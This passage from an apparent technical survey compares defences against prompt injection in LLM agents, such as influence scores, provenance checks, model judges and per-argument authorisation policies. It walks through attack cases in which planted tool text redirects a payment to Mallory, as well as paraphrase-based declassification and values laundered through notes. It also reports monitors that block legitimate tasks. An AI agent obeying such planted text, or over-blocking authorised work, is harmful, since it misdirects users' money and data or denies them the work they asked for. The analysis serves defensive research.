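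The purchasing agent's final email could hide a changed decision in the same way. Without the 2-star review, the agent might choose supplier K, find that K is out of stock and write to L after all. The final email would be the same with or without the review, even though the review changed the agent's first choice. A tracker that compares every action after the change, including its arguments, would detect the difference.

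## From traced influence to a decision about the action

Even a tracker that finds every link shows only what influenced an action, not whether the user authorised that influence. Ahad and colleagues illustrate this distinction with a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice without giving her account number. The agent looks the number up with a banking tool, so the tool's result has to influence the transfer, but the user chose the recipient. If text returned by the same tool makes the agent pay Mallory instead, the influence arrives through the same channel, but nobody authorised it.

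The label "untrusted" is correct for both transfers. A policy that blocks every transfer with this label stops the payment to Alice, and a policy that accepts any influence from the banking tool allows the payment to Mallory.

### A test with 24 matched cases

Defences such as CausalArmor and AttriGuard apply counterfactual tests to tool calls to find actions that depend too heavily on external text. Ahad and colleagues examined whether such tests respond to a lack of authority or only to a value's source.

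The researchers started with 29 consequential actions from harmless benchmark tasks. When the user had stated the value the action needed, the user's request had more influence than the external text in 75% of cases. When the agent had to get the value from a tool, this fell to 17%. These tasks also differed in other ways, so they built 24 cases in which they could change one thing at a time. The cases cover four actions: sending money, sending an email, adding a user to Slack and adding a participant to a calendar event.

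In the first version of each case, the user supplies the value. In the second, a tool supplies the same value, and the action stays the same. In the third, the action changes to one that the user didn't authorise, such as paying Mallory. The score is the influence of the user's request minus that of the external text, as in CausalArmor, so a lower score looks more like an attack. Two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, each scored all the cases:

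| Change | Still authorised? | Average change in score, Llama | Average change in score, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value comes from a tool instead of the user | Yes | −1.18 | −1.01 |
| The action then changes to an unauthorised one | No | −0.53 | −0.46 |

The first change lowered the score in all 24 cases with both models. With Llama, the influence of the user's request fell by 0.43 on average and the influence of the tool's result rose by 0.75, which together make up the 1.18. The score correctly followed the value to its new source. It also fell when the action became unauthorised, so it contains information about attacks. But the harmless change had a larger effect on average, and its effect was larger in 23 of the 24 cases with Llama and 14 of the 24 with Gemma.

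Adjusting the alarm threshold doesn't solve this. At a threshold that flagged none of the authorised actions, the Llama scores caught only 12 of 48 unauthorised ones and the Gemma scores caught 18.

AttriGuard works differently, because it reruns the agent with reworded external text and compares tool calls. Ahad and colleagues ran it 240 times on authorised actions and 240 times on unauthorised ones, in tests that included instructions conflicting with the user's request:

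| Result | Authorised | Unauthorised |
|---|---|---|
| The rerun proposed the same call, so AttriGuard allowed it | 70 | 138 |
| AttriGuard sent the call to its model judge | 169 | 101 |
| The judge blocked the call | 112 (66% of those judged) | 86 (85% of those judged) |
| AttriGuard blocked the call, in total | 113 (47.1%) | 87 (36.3%) |

The judge was stricter with unauthorised calls, but fewer of them reached it. The totals show that a good judge is of limited use if an earlier step decides which calls reach it. They don't prove that AttriGuard blocks authorised actions more often than unauthorised ones, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from unauthorised actions being blocked 36 points less often to 15 points more often.

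### What the designers of the defences could answer

The 24 cases are artificial, and the models scored researcher-written actions instead of choosing their own, so the results don't show how often the problem occurs in practice. Ahad and colleagues also had no code for CausalArmor, so they rebuilt its score from the published formula.

Kim and colleagues could reply that when CausalArmor flags a text, it cleans the text rather than refusing the action. They describe a cleaning model that receives the user's request and the definition of the proposed tool, so that it can remove instructions and keep facts. Alice's account number should remain in the text, and the agent can then propose the same transfer again. A false alarm would mainly cause a delay. In the reconstruction, 18 of 26 harmless decisions triggered cleaning, which took about 2.4 seconds on average. Ahad and colleagues didn't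 establish that any of these tasks failed as a result.

AttriGuard, by He and colleagues, already allows for legitimate influence by defining a call as suspect only if external text influenced it more than the user's task warrants. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to read a web page and email Alice if it is in English, or Bob if it isn't. The page's language is allowed to determine whether the agent emails Alice or Bob, but an attacker who wants the agent to email Carol needs influence that the user never granted.

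AttriGuard also did better when Ahad and colleagues let agents finish their tasks. On 14 natural tasks with a conflicting instruction in the external text, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and in 2 of 70 with it. The authorised outcome occurred in 38 runs without it and 47 with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

In these runs, the agent continued after a block, and it achieved the authorised outcome in 12 of the 13 runs where AttriGuard had blocked an unauthorised action. It failed to do so in all nine runs where AttriGuard had blocked an authorised action. A bug in the tested version also let 18 of 168 consequential calls skip the usual check straight after a block.

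These replies are reasonable for systems meant to stop attacks. But a tracker's influence score can't measure authorisation, because getting a value from a legitimate tool instead of the user changes the score without changing what the user allowed.

### Which argument, which source, whose choice

A policy can make the distinction if it looks at each argument of a tool call separately. Let R(x) be the set of sources that reached argument x, and let D(x) be the set of sources that the user has allowed to determine it. The call passes if

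R(x) ⊆ D(x) for every argument x

The choice of tool can be treated as another argument. For the transfer, D(recipient) contains only the user's request, while D(account number) also contains Alice's entry in the bank's records. If a planted text changes the recipient to Mallory, that text is in R(recipient) but not in D(recipient), so the policy blocks the call.

*ToolFence* (2026) uses a similar rule. A model judges each call by whether each argument came from the user's request, a named tool or the agent itself. If the user asked the agent to get a value from a particular source, a value from that source is authorised. This works only if sources are defined narrowly. A banking tool may return both Alice's record and a payment description written by a stranger, and a policy that labels both as "the banking tool" can't separate them.

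The same argument name can also carry different risks in different tools. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* gives the example of an argument called "query", which may be harmless search text in one tool and a command that changes a database in another. D(x) therefore has to be set separately for each tool.

The safe choice is to treat a value as hostile when its origin is unknown. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) builds a graph of the sources behind each argument and applies this rule to any source it can't identify.

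For the purchasing agent, the policy might look like this:

| Part of the email | Sources that reached it | What the company allows | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of supplier L | Three reviews, company rule | Ratings may rule out a supplier | Allow |
| L's email address | The company's contact list | Only the contact list may supply it | Allow |
| Offer of 47,500 euros | Budget note | The note may set the price | Check what the offer reveals |

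In the first row, influence from untrusted reviews is acceptable because the company's own rule is to use ratings. If a review supplied the email address, the same policy would block the email. The last row needs a second check because permission to use the budget note doesn't include permission to reveal the company's limit to supplier L.

Under this kind of policy, the harm from a tracking error also depends on which part of the action it affects. Falsely detecting that the reviews influenced the choice of supplier does no harm, because the policy allows that influence anyway. Falsely detecting that a review influenced the email address would block a legitimate email, and missing real influence on the address could let an attacker redirect the email.

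Users rarely write down D(x), so the system has to infer it from their request. Leaving this to the agent's own model is risky. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) tested models on 450 tasks, with separate rules for the choice of tool and for each argument. Changing only the authority of the evidence's source changed the model's action in 5.4% of cases where the evidence competed with the authorised choice and in 1.7% where it supported that choice. The models responded to authority but didn't fully keep unauthorised evidence out of their decisions.

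### ProvenanceGuard

ProvenanceGuard, the system in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, looks for evidence that a proposed call matches the user's request. Its designers had honest mistakes in mind, such as paying someone when the user wanted to request a payment, and not attacks. It checks only tools that change something, and blocks a call as soon as one of three checks fails:

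1. **Tool.** A language model compares the tool's documentation with the step of the agent's plan that the call is meant to carry out. A tool that sends money fails if the step is to request $30.
2. **Parameters.** The model decides which arguments should come from the context, then looks for evidence for each one in the user's request or earlier tool results. The values don't have to match exactly. If the user owes two months' rent at $850 a month, that supports a payment of $1,700. A payment of $300 fails if the user said $30.
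3. **Interpretation.** The model looks for other actions that would fit the request equally well. If a user says "handle it" about a payment request, the agent could pay or decline, so ProvenanceGuard stops it from choosing. The model doesn't see the proposed action during this check, which keeps it from simply defending the agent's choice.

The designers tested ProvenanceGuard with 11 language models on recorded runs from two benchmarks. The runs from Agent-SafetyBench mostly involve requests with missing information. WorkBench has office tasks with known correct actions. They compared ProvenanceGuard with a model that simply judged whether each action was misaligned, and with a single prompt that contained all three checks:

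| Average over 11 models | Simple judge | Single prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned runs missed, Agent-SafetyBench (148 runs) | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
| Misaligned runs missed, WorkBench (62 runs) | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| Aligned runs stopped, Agent-SafetyBench (34 runs) | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Successful runs stopped, WorkBench (326 runs) | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |

Much of the improvement in finding misaligned runs comes from asking for evidence, since the single prompt already does much better than the simple judge. Splitting the checks into separate steps mainly reduces unnecessary stops on WorkBench. The gains are uneven, though. With GPT-5, ProvenanceGuard missed 7.4% of WorkBench's misaligned runs, while the simple judge missed 2.3%.

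The small rise in unnecessary stops on Agent-SafetyBench isn't statistically significant, but 34 aligned runs are too few to rule out a real increase. The benchmarks didn't record the agents' plans, so GPT-5 reconstructed them from the actions. A plan inferred from an action may match that action better than the agent's real plan did.

ProvenanceGuard would need changes before it could enforce the policy above. Its parameter check accepts evidence from any earlier tool result, even if the user never gave that source authority over the argument. It also doesn't verify the agent's plan, so if a planted text has already changed the plan to "pay Mallory", Mallory's account number in the same text counts as evidence for the payment. ProvenanceGuard does not check the provenance of free-form arguments, such as the body of an email, although a secret can leak through them.

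The interpretation check has the opposite problem. It can reject a choice that the user has delegated to the agent. If two suppliers meet the company's rule and the user asked the agent to pick one, both emails fit the request. By the system's definition, the agent then has to ask the user, even though the user wanted it to decide.

### Tracking first, then reviewing

A tracker can find the sources that influenced an action, and a language model can then review only those flows. GIF's model judge works this way.

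When Cai and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 review the 203 TaintBench scenarios that NeuroTaint had flagged, they compared it with three other reviewers:

| Reviewer | Real flows blocked, out of 187 flagged | False alarms remaining, out of 16 | Recall over all 200 real flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 126 | 0 | 0.630 |
| gpt-4.1 | 169 | 1 | 0.845 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 172 | 1 | 0.860 |
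| Claude Opus 4.6 | 179 | 0 | 0.895 |

The reviewer can't recover the 13 real flows that NeuroTaint missed, so overall recall can't exceed 187/200 = 0.935. Overall recall is the product of the two stages' rates, which for gpt-4.1-mini is 187/200 × 126/187 = 0.630.

The figures are hard to read as a measure of good decisions. The reviewers judged safety rather than influence, so a reviewer that correctly allowed a harmless flow would score lower on recall. Cai and colleagues list the source, the action and the tool history among the information given to the reviewers, but they don't list the user's request separately. Without the request, a reviewer can't reliably tell whether a payment should go to Alice or Mallory. The list also includes the scenario's identifier and the type of flow, which may have revealed some answers.

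Ahad and colleagues tested a similar arrangement on actions they knew to be authorised or unauthorised. When the external text agreed with the user, AgentWatcher, a monitor that applies written rules to the most influential text, flagged 4 of 24 authorised actions and 21 of 24 unauthorised ones. When the text conflicted with the user's request, it flagged all 48 actions, authorised or not. The monitor apparently reacted to the suspicious text even when the agent had ignored it and done what the user asked. In a separate test on 200 attacked tasks, AgentWatcher reduced successful attacks from 16% to 0% but cut the share of tasks completed from 60% to 28%.

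A reviewer therefore needs to see the user's request and what data flowed into each argument, as well as the text that influenced the action. It can then recognise that a planted instruction was in the prompt but the recipient still came from the user.

### When a label can be removed

A system may remove a label as an error if the source didn't reach the output. Evidence of this can come from a calibrated tracker with a known rate of misses, or from a new answer that the model has written without the source. If the source did reach the output, removing the label is declassification or endorsement. Better tracking can't justify either, because the label is already correct, so someone with authority over the data has to decide.

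Such a decision should specify what the system may release, to whom, when and how often. The sources it concerns should be unable to influence it, as with Randori's endorsement decisions. Mid-task approval is safer if the person sees the exact value and recipient, rather than only the agent's explanation, which planted text may have influenced.

Ordinary code makes it easier to state what a release reveals. Suppose a program sets the purchasing agent's offer at 90% of the budget limit, rounded down to a multiple of 5,000 euros. For a limit of 48,000 euros, 90% is 43,200 and the offer is 40,000. A supplier who knows the formula can work out that the limit is at least 44,444 euros and below 50,000, and the company can decide in advance whether revealing that range is acceptable. If a model chooses the price freely, nobody can state such a range. The approval should also cover only a fixed number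 of offers, since offers calculated from the same limit with different formulas or rounding would narrow the range.

An independent check can justify endorsement. If the agent finds Alice's account number in an email, the program can compare it with the bank's record. If the two match, the program can use the number from the record, with the record's label. This makes the number trustworthy, but the rest of the email stays untrusted.

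Having a model reword the text meets none of these conditions. A paraphrase can preserve everything that matters. If each possible secret S leads to a different output f(S), the output carries as much information as the secret itself:

I(S; f(S)) = H(S)

Here H(S) is the information in the secret and I(S; f(S)) is the part of it that the output reveals. A summary usually loses some information, but the model decides what to leave out, and the source can influence that decision. If rewording removed labels, the attacker in TaintBench's patient-note scenario could have declassified the note just by asking for a paraphrase, even though the memo still gave the diagnosis and the name of the drug.

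Rewording doesn't make untrusted text trustworthy either. AttriGuard's rewriting, for example, deliberately keeps facts such as the recipient of a payment, so the agent can still copy an attacker's account into a transfer. Rewriting can also lose details the agent needs. In He and colleagues' tests, agents that worked only from the rewritten text completed 62% of harmless tasks, compared with 71% when AttriGuard used the rewritten text only for checking.

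A value can also seem to gain a new origin when the agent repeats it. Suppose a planted text supplies Mallory's account number, the agent copies it into a note, and a later call reads the note. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) describes SARA, a defence against this. SARA normally accepts an argument that a successful earlier step supports. But if the value matches one already traced to a suspect source, its reappearance in the history doesn't count as support, and it needs independent support from the user's request or an explicit authorisation. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* applies the same principle to transformed values, which keep the combined labels of all the values that contributed to them.
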